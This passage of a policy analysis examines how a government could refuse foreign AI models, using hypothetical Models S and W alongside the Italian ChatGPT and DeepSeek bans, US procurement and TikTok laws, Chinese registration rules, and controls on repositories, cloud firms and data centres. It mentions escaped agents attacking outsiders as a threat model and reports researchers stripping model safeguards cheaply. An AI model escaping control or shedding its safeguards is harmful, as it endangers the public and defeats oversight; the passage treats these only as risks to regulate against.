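Suppose the developer of Model W has no office or money in Europe and ignores a request to withdraw the model. The Commission could fine the developer up to 15 million euros even if it earned nothing from the model, but courts in other countries rarely enforce such foreign fines. The authorised representative might resign, and a developer that wanted to avoid the Act might never have appointed one. The Commission would then need help from internet companies and repositories, or from data-protection authorities, which can restrict AI services under their own law.

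Supporters of the Act can answer that the largest developers don't behave like this. They have European offices and business customers, and a bank or carmaker would hesitate to depend on a model that its supplier continued to sell illegally. This answer is convincing for Model S but much weaker for Model W.

### The political cost of a withdrawal

The Commission would also have to be willing to use its powers against a leading American model. The US government already presses the EU to weaken its digital rules, and it might respond to a withdrawal with tariffs or a complaint under world trade law. Withdrawing the model would also hurt European companies that rely on it.

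The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, denied that the Act was "just a set of rules on paper". The open letter's signatories want the Commission to use its full range of enforcement measures, including removal from the market and fines, and argue that this would also benefit European companies. The EU is also seeking a global agreement through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. The EU hopes that the Democrats' victory in the November 2026 elections for the US Congress has made such an agreement more likely, according to Uuk's summary of a Financial Times report.

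Cornelißen considers a recall unlikely but no longer unthinkable. A restriction might remove only certain versions or functions from the European market. If the Commission mainly worried that Model S could attack other computers, for example, it could ask the developer to withhold autonomous hacking tools and leave the rest of the service running. That would harm Europeans far less than a full withdrawal, so the developer would have more reason to take the threat seriously.

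## Blocking a foreign service in practice

Since 2023, governments have kept foreign AI services out of their countries mostly by using older laws on privacy, government purchasing and national security, without waiting for a law like the AI Act. A government that refused Model S on safety grounds could use many of the same methods and would face the same evasion.

### ChatGPT in Italy

On 20 March 2023, ChatGPT had a data breach. Ten days later, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, issued an urgent order that temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy. Article 58 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows an authority to limit or ban such processing, and was the legal basis for the order. A chatbot has to process whatever its users type, so OpenAI could not obey the order and keep serving users in Italy. OpenAI blocked those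 users itself and offered to cooperate, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory.

OpenAI's managers met the Garante by video on 5 April. Six days later, the Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set nine conditions, seven of which OpenAI had to meet by the end of the month to get the ban suspended. For example, it had to explain how it used personal data in training, let people object to this use, and ask users their age. It had longer to run an information campaign and introduce proper age checks. ChatGPT was available in Italy again by 28 April, according to Chan's *ChatGPT is back in Italy after OpenAI met regulators’ privacy demands* (2023).

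Many Italians looked for ways around the ban while it was in force. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared the hourly coding output of more than 8,000 professional GitHub users in Italy and other European countries. Italian output fell by around 50% in the first two business days after the ban and then recovered. The use of tools for bypassing censorship rose significantly, including Tor, a network that hides a user's location. *Beyond Code* (2025) estimates a much smaller immediate drop in productivity, 8.7%, but also finds that Italians searched more for "VPN" during the ban. A VPN, or virtual private network, can make a user appear to be in another country. Neither study's data show which developers got around the block, so some may have gone back to working without ChatGPT.

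The Garante continued its investigation and fined OpenAI 15 million euros in November 2024. On 18 March 2026, the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the fine without deciding whether OpenAI had broken the law. Ireland's data protection authority had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its European base in February 2024, and the court held that the Garante should then have handed the case to Ireland. The GDPR still allows a national authority to take urgent provisional measures for up to three months. Italy could therefore probably impose a short block on OpenAI today, but a longer one would need the cooperation of other European authorities.

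### DeepSeek in Italy

The Garante's second order went much less smoothly. In January 2025, millions of people downloaded Chinese developer DeepSeek's chatbot app within days. On 28 January, the Garante asked the company how it handled Italians' data. DeepSeek replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market, did not plan to, and was not subject to the GDPR. It had also removed its app from the Italian app stores.

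The Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) rejected this argument, because the GDPR applies to foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU. It found that DeepSeek had no representative in the EU, published its privacy policy only in English and stored data in China without the required safeguards. It ordered the company to immediately stop processing the data of people in Italy.

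But the website stayed online, and people who already had the app could keep using it. Longo explains in *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)* that the Garante had no legal power to make internet providers block a service over privacy. Italy had given authorities this power for illegal betting and copyright infringement. The Garante wrote to an association of internet providers, which said it was open to discussion but did not block the service.

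Another Italian authority, the competition and consumer regulator AGCM, had more success. In April 2025, it opened a case about DeepSeek's failure to warn users properly that its chatbot makes things up. DeepSeek attended a hearing and offered to display warnings in Italian, translate its terms of use and reduce the number of false answers. The AGCM (2025) made these commitments binding in December and described the translated terms as the site's first adaptation to a particular country. Italy had therefore negotiated improvements to a service that couldn't work without processing Italians' data, after ordering DeepSeek to stop processing that data.

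| | ChatGPT, 2023 | DeepSeek, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal ground | Breaches of the GDPR | Breaches of the GDPR, including storage in China and no EU representative |
| Company's response | It blocked Italian users and negotiated. | It denied that the GDPR applied and removed its app from Italian stores. |
| What stayed reachable | The service, through VPNs and similar tools | The website, and the app for people who had it |
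| Conditions for ending the ban | Nine, most with a deadline in April | None listed |
| Latest known position | ChatGPT is available. A court annulled the later fine. | The website worked in Italian in January 2026. The order has no reported end. |

The Star's *DeepSeek to customise namesake chatbot for Italian users following probe* (2026) describes the check used to determine the website's status. In July 2026, the Garante (2026) still listed the DeepSeek order among its actions from the previous year.

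### Why the companies reacted differently

OpenAI had started selling ChatGPT subscriptions in February 2023 and set up its Irish subsidiary six days before the Italian order, so it had good reason to protect its future in Europe. The Garante's conditions required new web pages and forms, not a different model. DeepSeek offered its chatbot for free, did not advertise in Italy and had no offices outside China, so it had little revenue to lose in Italy and no local assets to seize.

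This doesn't explain why DeepSeek cooperated with AGCM. The threat of a fine of up to 10 million euros may have helped, although the company could have ignored that too. A more likely reason is that AGCM wanted specific changes that were easy to make, whereas the Garante objected to how DeepSeek stored its data and didn't list steps that would end the ban. South Korea's experience supports this explanation. DeepSeek suspended new downloads there in February 2025 after the privacy regulator raised concerns, and resumed them in April after changing its privacy practices.

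However, an outside assessment of Model S would cost far more than translating terms of use, so neither Italian case shows that a developer would accept such an assessment.

### American bans on government use

The United States has restricted foreign AI mainly because of who owns it, beginning with government computers. The Defense Information Systems Agency moved to block DeepSeek in January 2025. Parts of the Commerce Department banned it from their devices in March, and Congress restricted its use in intelligence systems in December, according to BOL News' *Trump Bans DeepSeek AI for US Federal Agencies*.

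On 24 July 2026, the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and stop buying them. TechRadar's *DeepSeek AI tools banned from US government agency systems* quotes the official notice, which also covers other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations". The department feared that Chinese authorities could obtain government data and that the models might contain malware. The public learned of the order only on 19 October, after the 60-day period for agencies to request exceptions had ended.

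The ban on other companies' products closes a loophole, but agencies may struggle to enforce it. Anyone can modify an open-weight model and release it under a new name, and a buyer may not be able to tell which model a piece of office software uses. An agency would have to make suppliers declare which models their products use, and it would have to check at least some of those declarations.

The order may still affect people outside government. The Star's *Washington’s DeepSeek ban may deter US firms from adopting Chinese AI models* (2026) reports that the order could influence the choices of software firms and cloud providers. A company that sells the same product to a ministry and a bank might find it cheaper to remove DeepSeek from both versions. Country A could get a similar effect if its public sector bought a large share of the software sold there.

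China's commerce ministry demanded that the United States revoke the order and threatened "all necessary measures", according to The Korea Times' *China says US' DeepSeek ban disregards Xi-Trump consensus* (2026).

### American supply-chain rules

A 2019 presidential order lets the Commerce Department restrict private transactions in information technology if it finds that the technology poses an undue or unacceptable risk. The order covers technology from companies that a "foreign adversary", such as China or Russia, owns, controls or has jurisdiction over.

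In June 2024, the department used this power against Kaspersky, a Russian maker of antivirus software. Federal agencies had been removing Kaspersky's products since 2017, but private customers could still buy them. The department banned new sales from 20 July and software updates from 29 September. People could legally keep the copies they had, but antivirus software quickly loses value without updates. The same method would work even better against Model S but would do little against Model W, whose copies need no updates.

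A January 2025 rule on connected vehicles covers a class of products. From model year 2027, companies may not sell passenger cars in the United States with certain Chinese or Russian software for communication or automated driving. Similar limits on communication hardware begin with model year 2030. Carmakers and importers must declare that they comply, and Country A could demand comparable declarations from firms that build AI into their products. However, the American rule exempts most open-source software, so Country A would need different wording to cover Model W.

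The department could try to apply its powers to Chinese AI models without waiting for Congress. MacCarthy cites the analyst Paul Triolo, who lists a supply-chain restriction, emergency powers and a ban limited to critical infrastructure among the possible bases for an executive order. But the emergency-powers law behind the 2019 order protects the exchange of "informational materials", and a court relied on this protection in 2020 when it halted an early attempt to ban TikTok. Companies that distribute open weights could argue that the weights are also informational materials.

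ChinaTechNews.com's *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) relays an Axios report that officials were considering procurement limits and security warnings as alternatives to an outright ban. The federal bans on Chinese models publicly known by late October 2026 covered only government systems, so private companies could still use the models. A general ban would disrupt many of these companies. Chinese models process about 61% of the text that passes through OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many models, according to the National Law Review.

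The United States has gone further with machines. In 2026, the Federal Communications Commission announced a ban on imports of new foreign-made humanoid robots, according to Boston 25 News' *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems*. Such a ban is easier to enforce on robots than on software, because customs officers can stop a robot at a port but can't inspect every download.

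### Senator Hawley's import ban

Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill on 29 January 2025 that would ban imports of AI technology developed in China, exports to China, and many kinds of joint research. TechInformed (2025) reports that the bill would make downloading DeepSeek's R1 model illegal. Offenders could face up to 20 years in prison and fines of $1 million for individuals or $100 million for companies.

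Ben Brooks, a Harvard researcher who used to work for Stability AI, said the bill "would actually kill open-source". The penalties might deter companies, which have lawyers and keep records, but the government would struggle to find individuals who had copied a file. The bill would also criminalise some research for Chinese organisations, which could discourage scientists from studying the dangers of Chinese models with the people who built them.

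The bill had not advanced by May 2026, according to congress.wiki, and it will expire in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. It would be poorly targeted as a safety measure because it would ban even harmless Chinese models while allowing dangerous American ones.

### Registration in China

China requires approval before a generative AI service opens to the public. Its rules, in force since August 2023, cover services offered to people in mainland China. A provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. The rules do not apply to companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public.

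Under a 2024 technical standard, providers must assess their models with a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and a separate set of questions that the model should refuse to answer. The model has to refuse at least 95% of the second set. Much of the standard concerns political content, discrimination and privacy, so registration gives no assurance about CBRN weapons or loss of control. MacCarthy still thinks China could easily adapt its review system to restrict models for safety reasons.

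If a foreign service breaks the rules, the Cyberspace Administration of China can ask other authorities to take "technical measures" against it. In practice, this means blocking it with the filters that already keep many foreign websites out.

China has approved no American models, but Chinese experts still use them through foreign proxies. This is weak evidence of how well a determined government could block foreign models, because the Chinese authorities have tolerated the practice, as MacCarthy notes. They seem to have valued their researchers' access more than a complete ban. Their instruction to remove Anthropic's models suggests that they are becoming less tolerant.

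Country A could copy the requirement for approval without copying the censorship. It would have to decide whether to cover internal use, which the Chinese rules leave out. An agent used only by a power company's staff could do more damage than a public chatbot if it escaped their control.

### Blocking Model S step by step

Country A can act against Model S at several points. The leakage estimates below are judgements based partly on these cases, because nobody has measured every step.

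| Step | What it stops | Leakage to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Order to the provider | Ordinary accounts and business contracts | Low among firms if the provider obeys, and moderate among individuals with VPNs. Almost total if it ignores the order. |
| Order to app stores | New installations on most phones | High if the website still works |
| Ban on payments | Subscriptions and direct business sales | Total for free use, and moderate for customers who can pay a reseller |
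| Network blocking | Direct connections to the service | Moderate to high among people who know how to use a VPN |
| Procurement ban | Use by public bodies | Low for official purchases, but higher for private phones and AI hidden in other products |

The government should start with the provider, which knows its customers best. The provider can use their internet addresses to estimate where they are, as OpenAI did in Italy, and check their phone numbers and billing addresses. A VPN hides only the internet address, so checking all three would stop many more people, although some could still borrow a foreign account.

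App stores are the next easiest place to block a service, because Apple and Google do business in most countries and usually follow local orders. In August 2023, Apple removed more than 100 ChatGPT-like apps from its Chinese store shortly before the new rules took effect. But a chatbot works almost as well in a browser, so DeepSeek's disappearance from the Italian stores mainly inconvenienced its users.

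Country A could order banks and card companies to reject payments to the developer, as the United States already does for illegal online gambling. Customers might pay a foreign reseller instead, and the ban would not affect free accounts. It would still put pressure on the developer, which earns nothing from people who evade the refusal without paying.

Network blocking works even if the developer ignores Country A. Internet providers can either refuse to translate the service's name into an address or drop all traffic to that address. Users can avoid the first method by changing a setting on their device, and a VPN gets around both. Blocking an address can cut off unrelated websites that share it. In October 2024, Italy's system for blocking pirated football streams cut off access to part of Google Drive for several hours.

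None of these orders would necessarily stop a foreign travel website from using Model S for customer service. A customer's messages would go to the travel company's server abroad, which would pass them on to the developer. Country A's internet providers would see only an ordinary visit to a travel website. Country A can most easily enforce the import refusal against such companies if they have local offices.

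A procurement ban needs the least new law, since a government can usually decide what it buys. It also covers many of the hospitals and ministries where an escaped agent could do serious harm. Country A could impose it within weeks, while parliament debated the powers needed for the other steps.

### Refusing a service on safety grounds

Governments have already acted against AI services because of their output. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, xAI's chatbot, in January 2026 after people used it to make sexual images of others without their consent. Three "nudifying" services withdrew from Australia under regulatory pressure that June, according to Sun. Such images are plainly harmful. It is much harder to establish whether Model S could help someone make a pathogen, and the regulator would prefer to act before that happens.

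If the law made safety assurances a condition of sale, the regulator would not have to prove that a system was dangerous. The Garante acted against DeepSeek in two days, partly because a missing representative and an English-only privacy policy are easy to spot. A missing assurance file would be just as easy to spot, as long as the law clearly stated what the file had to contain.

The law also has to cover chatbots and agents explicitly. Britain's online safety regulator, Ofcom, decided that xAI fell outside its jurisdiction because Grok is not a service that lets users share content with one another. In Italy, the communications authority classed DeepSeek as a search engine and claimed jurisdiction, but the competition authority, AGCM, doubted this. Model S could stay on sale for months during disputes like these.

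The legal ground for a block determines what the developer has to fix, so privacy law is a poor shortcut for blocking a system over safety concerns. The Garante let ChatGPT return once OpenAI had met its privacy conditions, none of which concerned weapons or loss of control. If Country A banned Model S over its privacy policy, the developer could rewrite the policy and demand to be let back in, however dangerous the model was.

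Hosting a model locally can also solve a privacy problem without making the model any safer. The Garante's order covered data processing by two Chinese companies, and did not stop an Italian firm from running DeepSeek's open weights on its own servers, where the data would stay in Italy. If a model could help people make weapons, a local copy is at least as dangerous as the foreign service, because the original provider can no longer watch for misuse. A refusal on safety grounds therefore has to cover the model wherever it runs.

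The rule should also be the same for developers of every nationality. American supply-chain rules apply to adversaries, but many of the models Country A would worry about come from the United States, which may be its closest ally. Requiring the same assurance from every developer would cover those models and let any blocked developer return to the market by meeting the requirement.

Finally, leakage matters more for some dangers than for others. Suppose Model S has a million users in Country A and a refusal makes 90% of them stop. If the aim is privacy, the government has protected most people's data. But suppose 20 of the million want help with a weapon, and 12 of them get around the ban. The refusal has then stopped only 40% of the potential attackers. These numbers are invented, but people planning a serious crime are probably more willing than others to break a rule about software. Leakage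 is less of a problem with agents, because hospitals, banks and power companies are among the users most likely to obey.

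## Refusing to host a model

Banning sales does little against Model W, because its developer sells nothing in Country A. People download the model from websites and often run it on rented computers. Refusing to host models affects repositories that distribute weights, cloud firms that run models for customers, and data centres where foreign developers train or run their own models. These companies know different things about the models they handle, so the government can't give them all the same orders.

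### Repositories

The operators of a repository can see the files people upload, the descriptions that come with them and the number of downloads. If the repository requires an account, they can also see who downloads what. They can't see what people do with the files after downloading them.

Repositories can automatically recognise exact copies of a refused model by their *cryptographic hash*, a short code calculated from a file. Identical files have the same hash. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that DoorDash uses hashes to check the model files it runs. Country A could send repositories the hashes of refused models, and they could delete matching files within minutes. This check would miss slightly altered models, because changing even a single weight changes the hash.

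Judging unfamiliar models is much harder. Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026). A reviewer who spent ten minutes on each would need about 190 years of full-time work. Country A would have to limit the duty to very capable models and models derived from them.

Hugging Face already bans models designed to break into computers or write malicious code. But in July 2026 it hosted more than 6,500 models whose labels indicated someone had removed their safeguards, as Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*. In October it took down one that its uploader had advertised for cyberattacks, but similar ones stayed online. Removing a model's safeguards doesn't prove the uploader wanted to attack anyone, so a rule about purpose is hard to apply. A rule about what the model can do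 would be clearer, though someone would have to test the model.

A repository that refused models could lose many of its users. *Hugging Face CEO* (Stan, 2026) reports that Chinese models account for 41% of Hugging Face's downloads. A repository that faced heavy fines might close its site to Country A, and universities there would then lose the harmless models too. Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face makes such a closure a little less likely, because a company that also sells chips in Country A has more business to lose there.

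### Cloud firms

A cloud firm can offer Model W as a ready-made service, in which case it knows which model is running and can record customers' requests. It can also rent out empty servers on which customers install whatever they like. It then knows who the customer is, how many chips they use and how much data they transfer, but usually not which model they run. Some customers use confidential computing, which encrypts data even while a chip is processing it, to keep the cloud firm from seeing it.

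Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) proposes restricting who can send requests to a model, which requests they can send, and at what scale. A cloud firm could enforce all three limits on a ready-made service, but only the limits on customers and scale when it rents out a server. Country A could therefore ban cloud firms from offering Model W without a safety assurance, and require customers who rent many chips to declare which models they run.

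Checking a catalogue of ready-made services costs little because it contains far fewer models than a repository. The larger cost is lost business. Uren notes that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token (the small piece of text by which providers charge) as Chinese ones. A company that relied on the cheaper models might rent servers in a neighbouring country instead.

A cloud firm may also run a refused model without realising it. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its flagship model on one from Moonshot AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. A cloud firm that hosted it might see only Anysphere's name. In November 2026, the Republican chairmen of two US House committees recommended an "AI bill of materials", as Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*. If this meant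 listing every model inside a product, cloud firms in Country A could ask customers for the list.

### Data centres used by foreign developers

A foreign developer may rent a large part of a data centre to train or run its own models. The operator knows who pays, how many chips they use and how much electricity those chips consume. It can often guess whether the chips are training a model or answering users' requests, but it can't tell how dangerous the model is.

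The US chip rule of November 2026 already makes operators collect some of the information Country A would need. Data centres outside the United States that serve companies from China, Russia and certain other countries must identify their end users, according to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*. They must also check whether Chinese state-owned companies control their customers, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*.

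The rule's licensing threshold is roughly the computing power of 330 advanced Nvidia chips. If each chip performed 10^15 useful operations a second, 330 of them would need about a year to reach 10^25 operations, the level at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Country A could use the same threshold to cover most serious training runs while exempting small customers.

Refusing a tenant costs the operator that tenant's rent until a replacement moves in. If the tenant had rented most of the building, the lost rent could ruin the operator.

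### The US TikTok law

The best-known law against hosting a foreign product is the US law of April 2024 on TikTok, the video app then owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. Counsel Stack's *Prohibition on transfer of personally identifiable sensitive data of United States individuals* (2024) reproduces its text. The law gave ByteDance 270 days, until 19 January 2025, to sell TikTok's US business. Without a sale by then, nobody could distribute or update the app through a US app store, or provide internet hosting that enabled its distribution to US users. Hosting includes file storage, cloud computing and rented virtual servers.

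The law does not let the government punish individual users. A company that breaks the ban can be liable for up to $5,000 for each American user who accesses, maintains or updates the app as a result. TikTok had 170 million American users, so a company that kept it available to all of them could have faced a maximum penalty of

170,000,000 × $5,000 = $850 billion

Even a 1% chance of the maximum penalty would mean an expected loss of 8.5 billion dollars, probably far more than any host could earn from TikTok. The law could therefore work through a few large companies, without the government looking for individual users.

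TikTok argued that the law violated the right to free speech. A federal appeals court found that the law targeted expression but that the government had a good enough reason for it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland*. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025) on 17 January 2025, one week after the hearing.

Wiggin and Dana's *Supreme Court Update* explains that all but one of the justices doubted whether free-speech protection applied, since the law does not directly regulate expression. The court nevertheless tested the law as if that protection applied. According to the Federalist Society, the court treated the law as content-neutral because Congress had acted over China's access to users' data, regardless of what the videos contained. Such a law has to pass only *intermediate scrutiny*, which means it must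 serve an important public interest unrelated to suppressing speech, without restricting much more speech than necessary.

The government won in court but did not enforce the law for about a year. Fitzhenry (2025) notes in *Supreme Court Rebuffs Free Speech Defense in Upholding TikTok Divestment* that President Biden, who was about to leave office, said he would not enforce the deadline, and that Donald Trump had promised a deal to save the app. On 20 January, Trump told the Justice Department to wait 75 days, then extended the delay several times. The law allows only one extension of at most 90 days, and only if binding agreements for a sale already exist. Trump approved a plan for a sale in September 2025, and a joint venture took over the American business in January 2026.

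Apple and Google still kept TikTok out of their American stores until mid-February 2025, when the attorney general assured them in writing that they would face no penalties. The threat of fines worked without any being imposed, but a president who wanted to keep a popular app could suspend enforcement. Country A could make this harder by giving enforcement to an independent regulator. Hosts would then have less reason to expect political pressure to save a popular model.

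### Adapting the law to AI models

Country A could copy the TikTok law's ban on distribution and hosting, but it would have to change the definitions. The law covers websites and apps that a foreign company operates, and the developer of Model W does not operate the copies that other people download. Except for ByteDance's products, the law also covers only services where users can share content and see what others share, which many chatbots don't allow. Country A would need to define a refused model by its weights and include models derived from those weights.

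The law also applies only to hosting for users in the United States, so an American data centre could legally keep serving TikTok to Brazilians. A government that wanted to use its data centres as leverage would have to ban hosting for foreign users as well.

A fixed penalty for each refused model would also suit repositories better than a penalty based on the number of users. Suppose a repository lets 3,000 people in Country A download Model W. At $5,000 per person, the maximum penalty is $15 million. If one of those people works for a company that runs the model in an app with a million users, the company's cloud firm could owe up to $5 billion, although the 3,000 downloads may do more lasting damage.

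The Supreme Court's reasoning might not protect an American ban on open weights. A copy that runs on an American company's own servers doesn't have to send data to China, so the government would have to rely on a different public interest, such as preventing people from making weapons. If the government objected to the information in the model's answers, opponents could argue that it was restricting speech because of its content, which normally requires a much stronger justification. Other countries' constitutions may allow such a ban more readily.

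### MacCarthy's certification proposal

In July 2026, MacCarthy proposed a way to restrict open models without banning all Chinese ones. A neutral technical body would write standards for cybersecurity, biological weapons and loss of human control. Authorised auditors would test models against them and certify those that passed. Cloud providers and repositories could host a foreign open-weight model only if it had a certificate. American models would need the same tests. MacCarthy thinks China might set up a similar system or rely on the American one.

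The proposal has an advantage over the TikTok law, because a developer can get its model admitted without selling its business. It is also simple for hosts, who only have to check whether Model W has a valid certificate, not judge whether it could help someone make a pathogen.

But the developer of Model W may not bother to apply, since it earns nothing from downloads. Country A could let anyone apply, such as a bank that wants to use the model or a cloud firm that wants to offer it. An auditor can download open weights and test them without the developer's help. These tests would not cover what happens inside the developer's laboratory, but the weights provide the most important evidence about a model that anyone can alter.

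### How the proposal would work on Model W

A certificate would come too late for many existing models. Chinese open-weight models accounted for less than 2% of OpenRouter's traffic in late 2024, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser's *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (2026). By August 2026, open-weight models, most of them Chinese, handled 60% of the tokens that American customers requested through the service. Uren adds that these figures leave out companies that run models on their own machines. Alibaba's Qwen models alone have passed one billion downloads, the National Law Review reports. One company may download the same model many times, but the total gives an idea of how many copies could remain after a refusal to host them.

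Businesses would probably replace their copies within a few years as better models appeared. A weapon-maker might keep an old copy, since a model that can now provide instructions for making a pathogen will still be able to do so in ten years. Certification is therefore much more useful for Model W's successor than for Model W, provided auditors test the successor before the developer publishes it.

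Renamed copies can also make a refusal to host hard to enforce, as they already do with procurement bans. Around 40% of new derivative models on Hugging Face are based on Qwen, according to the National Law Review. A repository could require uploaders to name the base model, and it could compare the weights of suspicious files with those of refused models. These checks would catch many lightly altered copies, but probably not a new model trained on a refused model's answers.

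The certificate would also have to lapse when someone changed a model substantially. Otherwise, an uploader could train a certified model on dangerous material and publish it with the original certificate. Country A could exempt changes that leave a model's capabilities about the same, as long as the original auditors had tested the original model with its safeguards off.

Foreign hosts are harder to control. China has its own repositories, and anyone in Country A could download Model W from one of them unless internet providers blocked it. Chatham House points out that people use gaps between jurisdictions to get around the rules when countries act alone. MacCarthy's plan would work better for the United States than for Country A, because the largest cloud firms and repositories are American.

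People could also share the weights directly with one another, without a central website. If Model W had a trillion parameters and each took up one byte, the file would be about a terabyte. Someone with a 100-megabit connection could download it in roughly 22 hours. Running the model would be much harder. At 80 gigabytes of memory per chip, the weights would need at least 13 chips, more than most individuals can afford. Compressing the model to a quarter of its size would reduce this to four chips but somewhat lower its quality.

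Cloud firms may be better placed than repositories to control the use of the largest models, because most people who obtain the weights still have to rent computers to run them. Cloud firms lack this advantage with small models. Gomes notes that free programs such as Ollama already run compressed models on ordinary consumer hardware, and future small models may be as dangerous as today's large ones.

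### The dispute over restricting open weights

Some critics believe that restricting open weights would make people less safe. Gomes argues that if a government restricts access without offering a supervised alternative, people turn to informal channels, foreign clouds and providers outside its reach, where nobody can watch for misuse. In a 2025 Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% knew or suspected that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. The survey concerned chatbots at work, so it is only indirect evidence about open weights.

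Defenders may also need open models. Hugging Face used a Chinese model to fight off the July intrusion. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, opposes an American ban on Chinese models because his company had to keep sensitive data on its own machines, which only an open model allowed, according to Qianlong's *抱抱脸CEO：在使用中国AI模型问题上 美国不要“自废武功* (2026). Hugging Face used a derivative that Nvidia had redistributed, so a ban that covered derivatives would have made it unavailable.

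Supporters of restrictions can point out that attackers benefit from the same freedom. Ding and Anderson cite a report by the security company CrowdStrike that hackers used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. Anthropic tested GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, and found that it could exploit known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In a separate set of tests, after researchers removed its safeguards, the model complied with every harmful request. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) says removing them costs a few thousand dollars. However, Anthropic competes with Zhipu, and all this evidence concerns hacking, not biological weapons.

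Gomes replies that closed models have a similar weakness. Researchers removed the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's own customisation service, using ten training examples and spending less than 20 cents. But OpenAI can monitor that service or shut it down, while the developer of Model W has no way to monitor or stop customisation once people have the weights.

Determined criminals could still remove a model's safeguards themselves. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts this but sees a difference between criminals doing that and a website offering the modified model to everyone. That difference probably matters a lot for hacking, because many attackers have limited skills. Refusing to host the model would do less to stop a well-funded group looking for help with a pathogen.

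Gomes's argument is also stronger for cloud firms than for repositories. Forcing a company to move from a local cloud firm to one abroad makes misuse harder to see, but blocking a download doesn't, because a person who runs Model W on a private computer is already unsupervised. Country A could therefore stop repositories from distributing Model W but let licensed cloud firms run it with filters and usage records. Universities and small businesses would keep most of the benefit, and cyber defenders with sensitive data could apply to run it on their own machines.

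Some Chinese developers have started to restrict their own models. Alibaba released its newest flagship Qwen model without the weights, and Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before publishing it. If more developers keep their best weights private, Country A will face fewer new models like Model W, and more foreign models will run in data centres that a government can inspect.

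### When a host has more leverage than a buyer

A country with many data centres may be able to put more pressure on a developer than the country's customers could. Suppose the developer of Model S makes 2 billion dollars a year in profit from services that run in Country A's data centres, and would need six months to replace the capacity. Losing the data centres would cost it 1 billion dollars, five times the 200 million a year it earns from Country A's customers.

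But the developer pays to move only once, whereas losing customers costs it money every year. If complying with Country A's demand cost 600 million a year, moving would be cheaper after 20 months. If Country A also banned sales of the model, moving would be cheaper only after two and a half years. A host therefore has the most leverage when the developer can't find other data centres quickly, and when the demand is temporary or cheap to meet.

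Few middle powers are in this position with American developers. Gomes cites estimates that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI computing power and China about 15%, leaving about a tenth for everyone else. American companies can do most of their work at home. Chinese developers can't legally buy the most advanced American chips, so they have more reason to rent them abroad.

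Recent events in Asia suggest that this rented capacity matters to both developers and hosts. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Zhipu postponed releases because it lost access to advanced chips after the United States tightened its rules. Data centres in the region were also left with spare capacity. A host that refuses a developer risks having unused capacity too, and spare capacity nearby would make it easier for the developer to move. DeepSeek is also adapting its models to Chinese-made Huawei chips, which would reduce its need for foreign data centres.

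The pressure on Zhipu came from the United States, which controls the chips, rather than from the countries that host them. The American rule also requires extra licences for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. If one of these countries imposed conditions that hurt American developers, it might have trouble buying more chips.

A host can still make demands that a buyer can't. It can directly regulate tests like those behind the Hugging Face intrusion if they take place in its data centres. Country A could include the following conditions in every large data centre's licence.

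| Licence condition | How to check it | What it helps prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Identify every tenant that uses more than 330 advanced chips, and its owners. | Contracts and company records | Developers that hide behind other firms |
| Declare all large training runs and tests of agents. | Comparison with electricity use and network traffic | Secret development of dangerous models |
| Keep hacking tests off the internet. | Inspection of network connections | Agents that escape and attack outsiders |
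| Be able to disconnect a tenant within minutes. | Unannounced drills | An escaped agent that keeps running |
| Publish no weights trained in the data centre without an assurance. | Certificate before release | Another Model W |

The last condition could protect people far beyond Country A, because it applies before anyone can download the model. A January 2026 American rule on selling certain chips to China is a partial precedent. It requires cloud firms to promise not to transfer weights trained on those chips, according to the National Law Review. A developer could break its promise and publish the weights, so Country A might require it to pay a large deposit and return the money only after an assessor has approved the model or the developer has shown that the model will stay private.

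Country A should publish its conditions before anyone builds the data centres. Imposing them later would give it more power over a developer that had already invested, since the developer could not move its data centre. But other investors would notice, and they would demand guarantees against new rules or build somewhere else.

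## Testing a refusal against world trade law

If Country A refuses Model S, the developer's home government can complain to the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose members have promised to open their markets to one another. The developer can't bring a case itself. A panel of experts would ask which agreement covers Model S, what Country A has promised, whether the refusal breaks that promise, and whether an exception excuses it.

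### Whether Model S is a good or a service

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) covers goods, and the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) covers services. The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT) limits the technical rules that governments may set for goods.

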